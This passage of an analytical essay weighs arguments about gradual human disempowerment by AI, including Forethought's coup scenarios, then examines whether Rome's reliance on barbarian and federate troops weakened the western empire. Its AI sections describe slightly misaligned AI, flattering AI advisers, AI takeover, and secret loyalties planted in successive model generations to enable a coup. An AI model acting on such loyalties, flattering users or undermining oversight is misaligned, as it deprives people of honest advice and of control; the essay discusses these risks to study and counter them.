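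Davidson asked why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. Perhaps it would, but those purposes conflict, and an AI that weighed security against liberty every day would be doing much of the governing, even if it weighed them well.

One co-author thought leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a bargain that offered a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI could do as it pleased. Leaders who accepted would gain an immediate advantage, and others would have to consider accepting too in order to keep up. Davidson thought the co-author was tacitly assuming misaligned AI, because a leader with obedient AI could hand over to a system that continued to represent the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people sacrifice the long term for the short term whatever tools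 they have.

Kulveit's side gives good reasons to doubt that holding office will be enough to direct an institution run by AI. But Davidson asked for a concrete account of how a president or chief executive who wanted to keep control would lose it, and the replies describe general pressures instead.

### When a handover might be an improvement

Davidson also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so an AI with better judgement and motives might get them more of what they want than their own decisions would, and in that sense increase their control. Once such AI exists, he says, leaving big decisions to people would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. Kulveit and colleagues worry about legislators relying on AI to draft and explain laws, but Davidson sees nothing wrong with this if the AI is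 well aligned.

The reply is again to ask whom the AI serves. A patient who lets a surgeon make the decisions can later sue or find another surgeon, and neither option depends on the surgeon's goodwill. Davidson's own condition is that people should first have strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Competing firms and armies might not wait for that evidence.

If they did wait, the remaining disagreement would be about values, and no experiment could settle it. Kulveit and colleagues consider losing influence a harm even when people live well, while Davidson mainly cares whether the decisions turn out well for people.

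### AI that is slightly misaligned

Davidson also tried to build the best version of the argument himself, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival countries or blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the models for customers. The AI persistently serves its users a little badly, though it doesn't seek power. People who use it anyway get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI deserves a share of the world's resources or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. People who object use less AI and fall behind. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give their owner less than 1% of the value and put the rest towards other ends.

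This would require the flaw to last for years, which Davidson doubts. Companies could set millions of AI systems to research a fix, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems aligned well enough to help would improve the next ones, which would help more. If the systems were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of an AI takeover. He admits that a flaw between these extremes might persist if it is very hard to work out what people would want on reflection, or if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

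Davidson argues that because gradual disempowerment would be slow, much of the work on it can wait. People would have years to study it as it happened, with powerful AI to help them. A coup or a takeover may leave no time to respond once people recognise it, so preparation for those has to start now. Waiting is reasonable if people keep the means to act, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose those means.

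### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

Much of the critique relies on AI giving honest advice. Before people lost control, someone would ask an AI where things were heading, it would answer truthfully, and people would change course. Consulting it about every decision might be too slow, but it would be enough for some shareholders, voters or officials to ask and act on the answer. Those with power to lose have a strong motive to ask.

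However, people already ignore a lot of good advice. Climate scientists have warned governments about emissions for decades, and governments have done less than the warnings called for. Leaders also choose their advisers. A president who doesn't want to hear that price controls cause shortages can appoint an economist who won't mention it, and could choose an AI the same way. Davidson suggests that companies might sell AI that flatters its users because users prefer it, and that when people pass on warnings from more truthful systems, others might take the warnings as personal attacks. He doubts it would go that far, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, which may make it more truthful about the rest, and because the companies' own employees would want accurate models.

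In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit supposes that everyone has a loyal AI representative, but points out that companies and governments would have them too. A person who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but the company's lawyers are still human, and the person might outwit them. A cheap personal model would probably lose to the most powerful system the company can afford. Companies also lose information and decide slowly today because they have to spread their thinking across many human brains, and AI would remove that handicap. Even if the law limited everyone to the same model, a company's systems could share information and follow one strategy, while personal representatives would pursue many different aims.

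For the sake of argument, Kulveit divides the world's present "agency", its capacity to pursue goals, into 60% for individuals, 20% for corporations and 20% for states. Suppose AI doubles what individuals can do and makes corporations and states five times as capable, multipliers that are also invented. If total agency starts at 100, individuals go from 60 to 120, while corporations and states each go from 20 to 100. The new total is 320, so individuals' share falls from 60% to 37.5% even though they can do twice as much.

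No one knows how large the real difference would be. Kulveit's research group, ACS, tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another, but had to cut the project to almost nothing for lack of money. He still thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, and he and his colleagues recommended something similar in their original paper. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, considers them one of the best available remedies. Kulveit thinks the representatives would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

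One reader of Kulveit's post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate under fixed rules, in a legislature as large as the population. Another asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders, which is similar to Davidson's question about presidents.

The advisers would probably help most in preventing the worst outcome. Davidson thinks they would be unlikely to miss a threat to everyone's life, but finds it more plausible that they would give too little warning of relative disempowerment.

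### Resistance from everyone else

Davidson relies on powerful people to object, but *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, predicts objections from the rest of the population. Jedlička argues that every feedback makes things worse both in Kulveit and colleagues' account and in a scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He also criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, because they assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

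Jedlička thinks this assumption is unrealistic because people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of what AI will become could set off protests, strikes or laws that change its development before that fear comes true. He calls this reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development, deployment or governance.

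Such resistance has precedents. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, and so may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs to it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates more heavily and has stronger social protection, the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. It would therefore be surprising if every country lost control in the same way.

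These precedents show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Resistance to AI would also face governments that had automated police and no longer needed the resisters' labour. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that such police would hold off a revolution, but he does not show that they would fail. Divergence between countries might even add to the pressure if careful countries lost ground to careless ones. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He gives better reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth than to doubt that it could happen.

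### Institutions that change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that society will change as fast, because they think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. That essay compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it as something like a separate species.

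Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also question forecasts in which AI automates AI research and progress explodes. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

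If they are right, institutions will need people for longer, and people will keep the influence that comes with being needed. That would give people more time, but it would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about slow change. Some of the bottlenecks are also people whose agreement is required, such as the regulator who approves a drug. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some bottlenecks by reforming institutions so that the benefits of AI arrive sooner. They ask, for example, what prevents more drug testing by computer simulation. Many such reforms may be sensible, but some would remove a point at which a person can refuse. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient to harm from AI, and they regard institutions as a source of stability, so they would presumably want to keep some of those points.

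### A small group with obedient AI

Davidson worries more about people who take power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report he co-wrote, starts from a point Kulveit and colleagues also make, that even dictators need other people and AI could remove this need.

The report describes several ways a few people could then seize power. A head of state might insist that military robots obey both his orders and the law, and developers hurrying because of a foreign rival might never settle which comes first. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the army bought. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into the state's own forces. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the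 plotters might not need most of the army. Forethought stresses that all of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025.

Solving alignment wouldn't prevent such a coup, since AI that does what its user wants would also do what a plotter wants. Forethought recommends that AI companies check their models for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

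Forethought also wants AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even when a country's leaders order it. An AI that puts the law above the president protects against dictatorship, but it is also a step towards the government Kulveit describes, in which machines serve the state and nobody in particular directs them. Both concerns can be met only if people can still change the law and the AI accepts the change.

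Davidson recognises a slower route to much the same result that requires no plot. Owners and officials let markets take their course, and everyone else loses influence. He finds this version of gradual disempowerment much more convincing than the one in which the owners lose influence too.

### Where the two sides part

The most important disagreement is probably about how much people must give up to stay in charge. The co-author who described the hundred-year bargain said his "true objection" was technical: safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors refuse to use it, even though they know how to build it. Davidson thinks an owner with aligned AI gives up little or nothing.

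Much depends on whether keeping people in charge delays a firm's growth once or slows it every year. If the careful firm in the earlier example spends a year making sure that its AI is aligned, and then grows at 8% a year like its rival, it will hold about 48% of their combined size for as long as both grow at that rate. If human control instead lowers its growth by three percentage points every year, as in the original version, its share falls to 20% after 50 years. Davidson's argument needs the effect to be more like the one-year delay, while Kulveit's needs it to be more like the slower growth.

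They also disagree about whether leaders could agree to hold back together. Davidson thinks they could, because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate. A co-author replied that negotiations can fail even when everyone would gain from an agreement, because there is often no obvious way to divide the gains. In his own version of the scenario, Davidson added that one country's AI might have to inspect the training data and code of a rival's AI to know that it would keep a promise, and no government would want to reveal those.

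Finally, they differ over who has to lose control before it counts as disempowerment. If a few thousand owners and officials still give the orders, Davidson calls that power concentration and would limit what those people can do with AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these people would keep control for long, so they also want to protect the institutions through which everyone else has a say.

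## The case that reliance on barbarian soldiers weakened Rome

Davidson wanted a concrete story of a ruler losing control against his will. In the 390s, people were already telling one about Rome. According to this argument, which historians call the barbarization thesis, emperors hired barbarians because it was convenient and ended up with an army they could neither trust nor replace.

### From Synesius to Liebeschuetz

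Synesius, a philosopher from Cyrene in North Africa, came to Constantinople in the late 390s as his city's envoy. In *On Imperial Rule*, a speech addressed to the young eastern emperor Arcadius, he compared Gothic soldiers to wolves and warned that a shepherd "must not mix wolves with his dogs", even if he has raised the wolves from cubs, because they will attack the dogs, the flock and the shepherd at the first sign of weakness. Synesius wanted an army of men who had grown up under the laws they defended, and complained that the government excused Romans from service while it armed Goths. He urged Arcadius to enlist farmers and, if necessary, even philosophers and the idlers at the theatre. Some scholars doubt that anyone could have spoken so frankly at court, though Livius' *Synesius, On Imperial Rule*, an online introduction to the speech, suggests that courtiers may have used an expendable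 philosopher to make their own case.

Vegetius complained instead that the infantry had lost the skill and discipline that he thought won wars. In *The Military Institutions of the Romans*, a handbook that historians date anywhere from the 380s to the 450s, he reported that soldiers gave up their traditional drill and stopped wearing breastplates and helmets after the western emperor Gratian died in 383.

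In *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776–1788), Edward Gibbon thought the use of barbarian troops became more common, more necessary and more fatal. Arther Ferrill's 1986 book on the military causes of Rome's fall linked their use to the decline in drill that Vegetius had described. Ramsay MacMullen, whom Bileta's *The last legions* treats as the thesis's leading modern advocate, gave the boldest figures. He wrote in 1988 that about half of a typical fighting force came from outside the Empire by the mid-fourth century, and most of it a generation later.

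Liebeschuetz (1990) makes a more careful case in *Barbarians and Bishops*. He thinks barbarians in the regular regiments were good professional soldiers, and that the army remained effective until its defeat at Adrianople in 378. Federate units then replaced the regular regiments as the main fighting force, and the government found them much harder to control.

Between them, these writers claim that barbarians fought worse than Romans, that they were less loyal, and that the state lost the ability to raise an army of its own. Popular accounts often treat these as a single claim. HistoryNet, describing the Gothic siege of Clermont in Gaul in 471, says the missing Roman army "had been there all along, made up of Goths", but those Goths served their own king, not a Roman regiment. The third claim could be true without the other two, since foreign soldiers might be brave and loyal and still leave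 an emperor helpless if he had no way to replace them.

### How emperors came to hire soldiers instead of conscripting them

Elton calculates that an army of 300,000 men, each serving 20 years, needed at least 15,000 recruits a year, not counting replacements for men who died or deserted. Some men volunteered, and the law obliged soldiers' sons to enlist. Most other Roman recruits came through an annual levy.

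The emperor Diocletian (reigned 284–305) set up this levy and assessed it on land, like a tax. A large landowner sent some of his tenants. Smallholders formed groups whose members took turns to supply one man (Álvarez Soria, *La barbarización del ejército romano*, 2018). In 375 the emperor Valens fixed the price of a recruit at 36 *solidi*, the standard gold coin. The member who gave up a man collected the others' shares and passed six *solidi* to the recruit for clothes and expenses. In a group of four with equal shares, he would collect 27 *solidi*, give away six and keep 21 for the labour he had lost.

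This spared the government from calling men up village by village, but it also let landowners decide whom to send, and they had good reason to keep their best workers. Liebeschuetz compares the system to a press gang. Officials tattooed recruits to make deserters easy to recognise, and sometimes locked the recruits up overnight on the way to their units. Some men cut off their own fingers to avoid service. Valentinian I ordered such men burned alive, while Theodosius instead made the provinces send two mutilated men in place of one sound one.

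Payment in gold suited almost everyone better than a levy of recruits. Landowners kept their tenants, and the emperor received money he could spend on soldiers who wanted to serve. Governors also liked it because they could overcharge. According to Ammianus, when the Goths asked for asylum in 376, courtiers congratulated the emperor Valens on his luck. They told him that the newcomers would make his army invincible and that the provinces could now send gold instead of their yearly recruits.

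Barbarians were keen to enlist, and many already knew how to fight. Since they had no farms or families inside the Empire, emperors could hope to move them between frontiers with less complaint. Liebeschuetz presumes that those who joined regular regiments received the same pay and veterans' benefits as Romans. If so, recruiting them kept labourers on the farms and reduced administrative trouble, but did not save money on wages.

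Federates could be cheaper still, because the government could hire a group for one campaign and disclaim responsibility for it afterwards, with no veterans to provide for. A group with its own leaders also needed fewer Roman officers. However, those leaders could use Roman pay to attract more followers. A history quoted by the blog Campus Mawrtius (2007) describes federate commanders who became stronger patrons by handing out Roman resources while remaining outside the army's discipline. An emperor who paid such a commander one year might have to negotiate with a more powerful man the next.

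The logic of each saving is clear enough, but these methods overlapped, and the laws don't show a steady shift from conscripts to hired bands. Constantine probably relied heavily on barbarian recruits when he invaded Italy in 312, long before the crisis at the Danube, and western emperors were still conscripting Romans in the 440s. Elton also stresses that payment in gold was occasional and required special legislation, which may be why so many laws mention it. Emperors imposed an extra levy on the highest-ranking families, which they collected in men in 402, 413, 423 and 428, in money in 407, 410 and 444, and in both in 412.

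### How many soldiers and officers were barbarians

Elton tested the part of the thesis that is easiest to measure. He took the officers recorded between 350 and 476 in *The Prosopography of the Later Roman Empire*, a biographical dictionary, and sorted them by origin. He relied on a man's name unless an ancient writer stated where he came from. He classed men whose names had Germanic endings, such as *-gildus* or *-ulfus*, as "probably barbarian" and nearly everyone else as "probably Roman". The resulting list has 739 entries, a few of them for the same man at different ranks.

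| Rank | Barbarians, 350–395 | Barbarians, 395–476 |
|---|---|---|
| Generals (*magistri militum*) | 16 of 54 (30%) | 29 of 112 (26%) |
| Regional commanders | 16 of 106 (15%) | 20 of 109 (18%) |
| Guard officers | 7 of 27 (26%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Staff officers and officer cadets | 9 of 48 (19%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Regimental commanders | 36 of 150 (24%) | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| All officers | 84 of 385 (22%) | 60 of 354 (17%) |

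Barbarians made up about a fifth of the known officers, and their share did not grow after 395. Elton also found the names of 134 ordinary soldiers and junior officers of the field army, and 28 of them, again about a fifth, were barbarians.

Names are an imperfect guide to origin, because barbarians sometimes took Roman ones. The general Victor, for example, was a Sarmatian, from a people beyond the Danube. Of 110 officers with Roman names whose origins are on record, eight were barbarians. If the same proportion held for everyone Elton listed as Roman, the barbarian share of officers would rise to about a quarter. Counting only the men whose origins ancient writers state, 48 barbarians and 102 Romans, raises it to about a third, though that may be too high because writers had more reason to mention an unusual origin. Elton concludes that barbarians made up between a quarter and a third of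 all troops, more than his tables show. He also counts men brought up inside the Empire, such as Stilicho, as Romans. That is reasonable if the question is where an officer learned his habits, but it lowers the barbarian total.

The evidence is thinnest for the years after 395, when the thesis most needs testing. Elton can name the holder for only 79 of about 72,000 years of regimental command in that period. Only 20 of his 134 ordinary soldiers can be dated after 400. The largest group among the 134 is 36 men from a cemetery at Concordia in north-eastern Italy, where the dead could afford stone coffins. On Elton's assumptions, at least a million and a half men served in the field army between 350 and 475, and he accepts that his sample of ordinary soldiers has no statistical significance.

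M. J. Nicasie's figures, which Bileta reports, are similar. About a quarter of the known officers between 342 and 395 had Germanic names, and more than 70% of generals were Roman at least until Adrianople. Nicasie must have counted many of the same men, so his figures are not fully independent evidence, and they end just as the western crisis begins.

Barbarians were also much more prominent in some periods than the averages suggest. Liebeschuetz finds that at least nine of the 16 generals known to have served Theodosius were not Roman by birth. The counts also depend on how historians classify men of uncertain origin. Liebeschuetz notes that only two of the 14 imperial guard officers named by Ammianus were certainly Roman. Elton, who assumes that doubtful cases with Roman-sounding names were Roman, counts 16 barbarians among 63 known guardsmen and their officers.

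Bileta adds good reasons to distrust the less direct evidence. A cavalry unit named after the Vandals consisted almost entirely of Vandals in the fourth century but only of Roman provincials in the fifth. Historians have long thought of the Cornuti, an elite regiment, as Germanic, but its only soldier known by name came from Dacia, in the Balkans. Barbarian customs are also weak evidence of soldiers' origins. Elton compares the Roman troops' use of a Germanic war cry, the *barritus*, with British paratroopers' use of "Waho Mahommed", a cry they picked up from Arab villagers in Tunisia during the Second World War.

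Bileta suggests that soldiers cultivated a barbarian style to set themselves apart from civilians. He is less convincing when he concludes that barbarian recruits strengthened the Empire and ensured that it survived into another century. He shows that the recruits could fit into the army, but not how the Empire would have fared without them. He also cites a count of names from the Concordia cemetery, in which 14 of 39 are Germanic, a higher share than in Elton's samples.

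This evidence makes MacMullen's barbarian majority unlikely among officers of the regular army. It does not show whether most ordinary soldiers in the western army were barbarians in, say, 440.

### Whether barbarians fought worse

Hardly anyone at the time thought barbarians made poor soldiers. Synesius expected the Goths to win victories, though he said they would shame him. When Julian commanded in Gaul, he offered to keep supplying barbarians for the eastern emperor's guard for the rest of his life, assuming that the East would never find enough first-rate soldiers of its own.

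Liebeschuetz thinks the army's quality fell after Adrianople because the new men had too few experienced soldiers to learn from. Theodosius enrolled so many Goths that, according to the historian Zosimus, they outnumbered the Romans in his Balkan units. Zosimus hated Theodosius and may have exaggerated, but the new army did lose badly in 380. A mass of Roman farmers sent into battle as quickly might have done no better. Vegetius's complaint that drill was neglected fits this explanation, since poor training would harm recruits from anywhere.

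In 388, Theodosius invaded the West with an army that included Goths, Huns and Alans. He defeated the usurper Magnus Maximus, whose western regiments had not suffered the losses at Adrianople. One campaign can't settle whether barbarians were worse soldiers, but this victory is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were.

### Whether they were less loyal

Elton finds few cases of treachery by barbarians in Roman service and concludes that they were no more treacherous than Romans. But he cites only nine passages from a century of warfare, too few to establish how often either group committed treachery. Four are about barbarians (one of these reports only a suspicion), two are about Romans, and three leave the culprit's origin unclear. Since barbarians were a minority of the army, these counts could even suggest that they were more likely than Romans to be treacherous.

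Most of the known barbarian traitors were officers in Roman service who were fighting their own people. The Romans executed Hortarius, a nobleman of the Alamanni east of the upper Rhine, for passing information to an Alamannic king. The Romans knew of this risk and usually posted barbarian officers away from their own people. After another Alamannic king, Vadomarius, raided Roman territory, Julian had him arrested. Within a few years Vadomarius was commanding Roman troops in Phoenicia, and in 371 he helped to repel a Persian invasion.

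Barbarian soldiers joined rebellions, but seldom on behalf of their own peoples. In 355 courtiers forged evidence of treason against Silvanus, a general of Frankish descent, and he proclaimed himself emperor because he expected nobody to believe his denials. He had thought of fleeing to the Franks across the Rhine but feared that they would kill him or hand him over. Five years later, Constantius II ordered some of his cousin Julian's best units to the East, and the troops in Gaul proclaimed Julian emperor. The order broke a promise to many of the men, recruits from beyond the Rhine, that they would never have to serve across the Alps.

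Bileta cites recent studies that find desertion was not much more common in the fourth and fifth centuries than before. The tattoos and locked doors were meant for conscripts from inside the Empire, who had more reason to run away than volunteers who had crossed the Rhine to enlist. The one serious counterexample is the defeat of 380, which contemporaries blamed largely on newly enrolled Goths who leaked information to the Goths they were supposed to fight. Theodosius had taken an obvious risk by using them so soon against their own people.

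No one has shown, then, that barbarian regulars rebelled or deserted more often than Romans did. Groups that had kept their own leaders or settlements have a worse record. In 399 Tribigild led a revolt of Gothic cavalry whom Theodosius had settled in Phrygia, in what is now Turkey. Liebeschuetz thinks they were probably federates of some kind. Alaric's followers changed sides repeatedly. Both these men and the loyal regulars included Goths, so the difference lay in who led them and what bargain they had made.

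### Whether Rome could still raise its own army

Elton doubts that the Empire ever ran short of men. Emperors kept rejecting slaves, cooks and anyone shorter than about 1.63 metres, and from 370 to 397 they let the imperial estates pay gold instead of sending recruits. A government desperate for soldiers is unlikely to have done either. A law of 406 did call on slaves to enlist, promising them freedom and two *solidi*, but Elton regards it as a one-off.

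However, the state may have been unable to conscript many of the men it had. Liebeschuetz points out that the eastern population was growing throughout the period, but the state had no system for a mass call-up like those of the early Republic. Villagers would defend their own village, but few wanted to march hundreds of miles for an emperor. In 397 the senators of Rome managed to keep their tenants out of the army even while Gildo, a rebel commander in Africa, was cutting off the city's grain. The exemptions that Elton takes as a sign of plentiful recruits may therefore show how much power landowners had. Elton thinks that emperors as forceful as Valentinian would have overruled the landowners. Neither historian can prove his case, because nobody knows how many men the annual levy produced.

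Elton's study of origins is weak evidence against Liebeschuetz's version of the thesis because it leaves out federates, the allied contingents that fought under their own leaders. The barbarian share of the regular army could stay the same while federates replaced the regulars. In an invented example, an emperor begins with 100 regulars, 20 of them barbarians, and ten federates. Later he has 40 regulars, eight of them barbarians, and 60 federates. Barbarians still make up 20% of the regulars, so a study like Elton's would find no change, but federates have grown from 9% of the whole force to 60%.

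Ancient writers describing campaigns after 378 consistently divided armies into Romans and barbarians, although the "Roman" units also contained many barbarians. Liebeschuetz infers from this that the "barbarian" units stood outside the regular army and came to do most of the serious fighting. Elton replies that allied contingents were never a permanent part of the army and served mainly in civil wars until at least the middle of the fifth century.

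Some of this dispute is about labels. Liebeschuetz counts units of individually recruited barbarians under Roman-appointed officers as federates, while Elton counts federate regiments of that kind as Roman. If Elton is right, the government had more control over its new troops than the word "federate" suggests. There are no reliable totals for federates at any date, so Liebeschuetz's argument is hard to prove or refute.

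The eastern empire also hired barbarians and survived, which suggests that hiring them was not enough to ruin a state. The East lost an army at Adrianople and settled the Goths in its territory. But after defeating Maximus, Theodosius rebuilt the eastern field army with regiments taken from the West. His successors' civilian ministers kept the army small and relied on diplomacy where they could. From the 460s the East also found good recruits among the Isaurians, who lived inside the empire in the mountains of southern Asia Minor.

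Of the three claims, only the one about the state's ability to raise an army holds up, and only in a limited form. In its last decades the western government depended on troops that it did not recruit or command directly and could not replace. It is much less certain that the government's earlier savings on conscription led to this dependence, because an emperor who can't pay regular soldiers will also end up relying on whoever is available.

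In the 460s, the garrison at Batavis, now Passau in Germany, sent some of its men to Italy to collect everyone's pay, and barbarians killed them on the road. The remaining soldiers disbanded because the money had not arrived, and only then did Severinus, the local holy man, turn to barbarian bands to protect the town. Novoscriptorium's *Raising an army in Post-Roman Europe* (2019) makes the general objection that anyone who blames Rome's fall on unpaid regulars and the federates who replaced them still has to explain why the state stopped paying, or how it lost the land that produced its taxes.

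## The case that invasion and lost taxes broke the Western state

Heather argues that the state stopped paying its soldiers because war had taken away the land it taxed. Two waves of armed outsiders crossed into the Empire, in 376–380 and 405–408, and many of them stayed. Fighting them destroyed regiments and ruined farmland. Treaties and conquests then removed provinces from the tax system, so the government could not afford to replace the soldiers it had lost. On this account, fifth-century emperors relied on federates because they had no alternative left. If so, Rome is a poor example of a state that lost its power by delegating it, because most of that power was gone before the emperors came to rely on federates.

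Bryan Ward-Perkins, another Oxford-trained historian, agrees. Lizzi Testa (2013), in *Los bárbaros y el Imperio*, describes his 2005 book *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* as a forceful return to the view that Germanic invasions dissolved the Empire. Ward-Perkins was arguing against scholars, many of them North American, who preferred words like "accommodation" and "seepage". The most influential of them, Walter Goffart, called the fall of the West "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Lizzi Testa summarizes Goffart as arguing that Rome fell because it had delegated its power, not because barbarians invaded it successfully.

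Ward-Perkins relies heavily on archaeology. Good pottery, tiled roofs and low-value coins became scarce in much of the West, which is hard to reconcile with a peaceful handover. This scarcity is better evidence that the end of the Empire hurt people than of what caused it. Lizzi Testa thinks both camps have overreached, though she blames Goffart's followers more than Goffart for accounts that almost leave out the wars.

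### Whether the Empire was already failing

Since the 1970s, archaeological surveys have undermined older histories, which often treated the invasions as the last blow to a ruined economy. Archaeologists collect the broken pottery that deep ploughing brings to the surface. They can date Roman pottery fairly well, and a dense scatter of it usually marks a settlement. Heather reports that in most provinces these surveys point to the fourth century as the countryside's busiest period, though parts of northern Britain and Belgium had not recovered from the troubles of the third century and Italy was past its peak. A busy countryside doesn't guarantee a full treasury, because landowners may keep what their tenants grow. But it is now difficult to argue that the emperors of the 370s lacked soldiers because the farms had failed.

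The peoples across the frontier had changed too. Between the first and fourth centuries, their farms became more productive, their numbers grew, and their kings began to keep permanent bands of warriors. Heather compares two coalitions to show the effect. The coalition Arminius led against Rome in the first century soon broke up, even though it had won. The Alamanni lost badly at Strasbourg in 357, yet their alliance survived, and within 20 years another of their kings, Macrianus, had forced Valentinian I to grant him good terms.

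Heather thinks the newcomers could beat the Western empire because it paid for a professional army by taxing farmland and had little else to rely on when it lost the land. He does not claim that they could have beaten every empire.

### What the wars did to the regiments

The best evidence for military losses is the *Notitia Dignitatum*, the official list of commands and regiments. In 1964 the historian A. H. M. Jones used it to distinguish the older western field regiments from those created since 395. Some regiments' names indicate when they were created, such as those honouring the emperor Honorius. Heather concludes from Jones's analysis that the western field army lost about 40% of its units in the 25 years to 420.

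Heather's 2005 book *The Fall of Rome* estimates somewhat higher losses. Of the 181 field regiments on the western list, 97 date from after 395 and 84 are older. If the West had started with about 160, roughly as many as the East, it had lost about 76, or nearly half. The army had grown on paper, but 62 of the 97 new regiments were frontier garrisons that the government had reclassified as field troops. This was cheaper than recruiting, but it weakened the frontier and did not turn the garrisons into first-rate soldiers. Without these garrisons, the field army had 119 regiments, about a quarter fewer than the assumed 160.

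The starting figure is an assumption, and it is probably too high. Theodosius had moved western regiments to the East after defeating Maximus, so the West may well have had fewer regiments than the East by 395. If it started with 140, it lost 56, or 40%.

Kulikowski goes further, arguing that officials amended the western half of the list piecemeal over many years, so it may not describe the army at any single date. A regiment might be missing only because a clerk forgot it. Kaldellis and Kruse similarly argue in *The Field Armies of the East Roman Empire, 361–630* that historians have poorly understood the eastern half and wrongly imposed it on more than two centuries of military history. The western army probably did suffer heavy losses during a generation of war in Gaul, Spain and Italy, but the list cannot support a figure as exact as 40%. Even a perfect list would not show whether Goths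 or other Romans had destroyed a regiment.

### Lost taxes and the loss of Africa

A ravaged province could cost the treasury almost as much as a lost one. Emperors cut taxes by up to 90% in areas where armies had fought, and Heather finds that such cuts normally lasted five years or more. By 420 the empire had lost Britain and was receiving much less money from Spain, southern Gaul and parts of Italy. *Subsidies for the Roman West* (Fischer and López Sánchez, 2016) dates the western court's first probable insolvency to just after the Goths settled in Aquitaine.

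North Africa had escaped most of this. *Settlement and Taxes* (von Rummel, 2011) describes a rich region, full of towns, that supplied a major part of the goods the state collected as tax and shipped to Rome. The Vandal king Geiseric crossed from Spain in 429 and took Carthage in 439. The government lost its best source of revenue and much of the food it distributed in Rome. A treaty later returned some of the poorer African provinces, but the war had badly damaged them. In 445 Valentinian III cut the taxes of Numidia and part of Mauretania to an eighth of the old rate.

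That law lets us estimate how many soldiers the lost taxes could have paid for. In *The Fall of Rome*, Heather calculates that the reduction cost the treasury about 106,000 *solidi* a year. He puts the annual cost of an infantryman at about six *solidi* and that of a cavalryman at ten and a half, so the money would have paid for nearly 18,000 infantry or 10,000 cavalry. The field army of Gaul had somewhat under 45,000 men if all its regiments were at full strength. The estimate leaves out the provinces around Carthage, which were richer and now paid nothing. It also assumes the government would have spent all the money on soldiers.

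Valentinian's other laws of the 440s responded to the same problem. In 441 he cancelled exemptions that had protected great landowners, the Church and even his own estates from various public burdens. He followed this with the money levy of 444 on the highest-ranking families, and then a new sales tax of one twenty-fourth, shared by buyer and seller. When he introduced the sales tax, he admitted that existing taxes could not feed and clothe the soldiers he already had, let alone new ones. He had reason to exaggerate when announcing a tax, but few emperors would choose to advertise a weak army.

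The West still contained a great deal of money. Olympiodorus wrote that senators of the second rank in Rome had incomes of 1,000 to 1,500 pounds of gold a year. A pound made 72 *solidi* (not 384, as Fischer and López Sánchez's conversion implies), so at Heather's prices 1,000 pounds would have paid 12,000 infantrymen. Olympiodorus may have exaggerated wildly, but even if he was out by a factor of ten, a few dozen such senators could have covered the shortfall from Numidia and Mauretania several times over. The western government could not collect enough of the money that existed, which is a political failure as well as a military one. Heather's account explains why the need for money became so urgent, but not why the richest people in the West contributed so little.

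The obvious remedy was to take Africa back. Fischer and López Sánchez list four campaigns between 431 and 468, some eastern and some joint. All were expensive and all failed. They also compared 112 hoards of gold coins from 11 regions and found many coins from Constantinople, especially in Italy. They suggest that eastern emperors were subsidising the West because they feared it would go bankrupt. Trade and rich families with estates in both halves of the Empire could also have brought some of the coins, so the hoards are suggestive at best. Nobody tried again on that scale after 468. In 476, the army in Italy mutinied over its pay and Romulus Augustulus lost his throne.

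### Illustration: an empire of six provinces

An example with invented numbers shows how one loss can lead to the next. An empire has six provinces, and each pays one unit of tax. The court, the officials and the capital's food together cost a fixed two units, and the army gets the remaining four.

| Provinces | Revenue | Other costs | Left for the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
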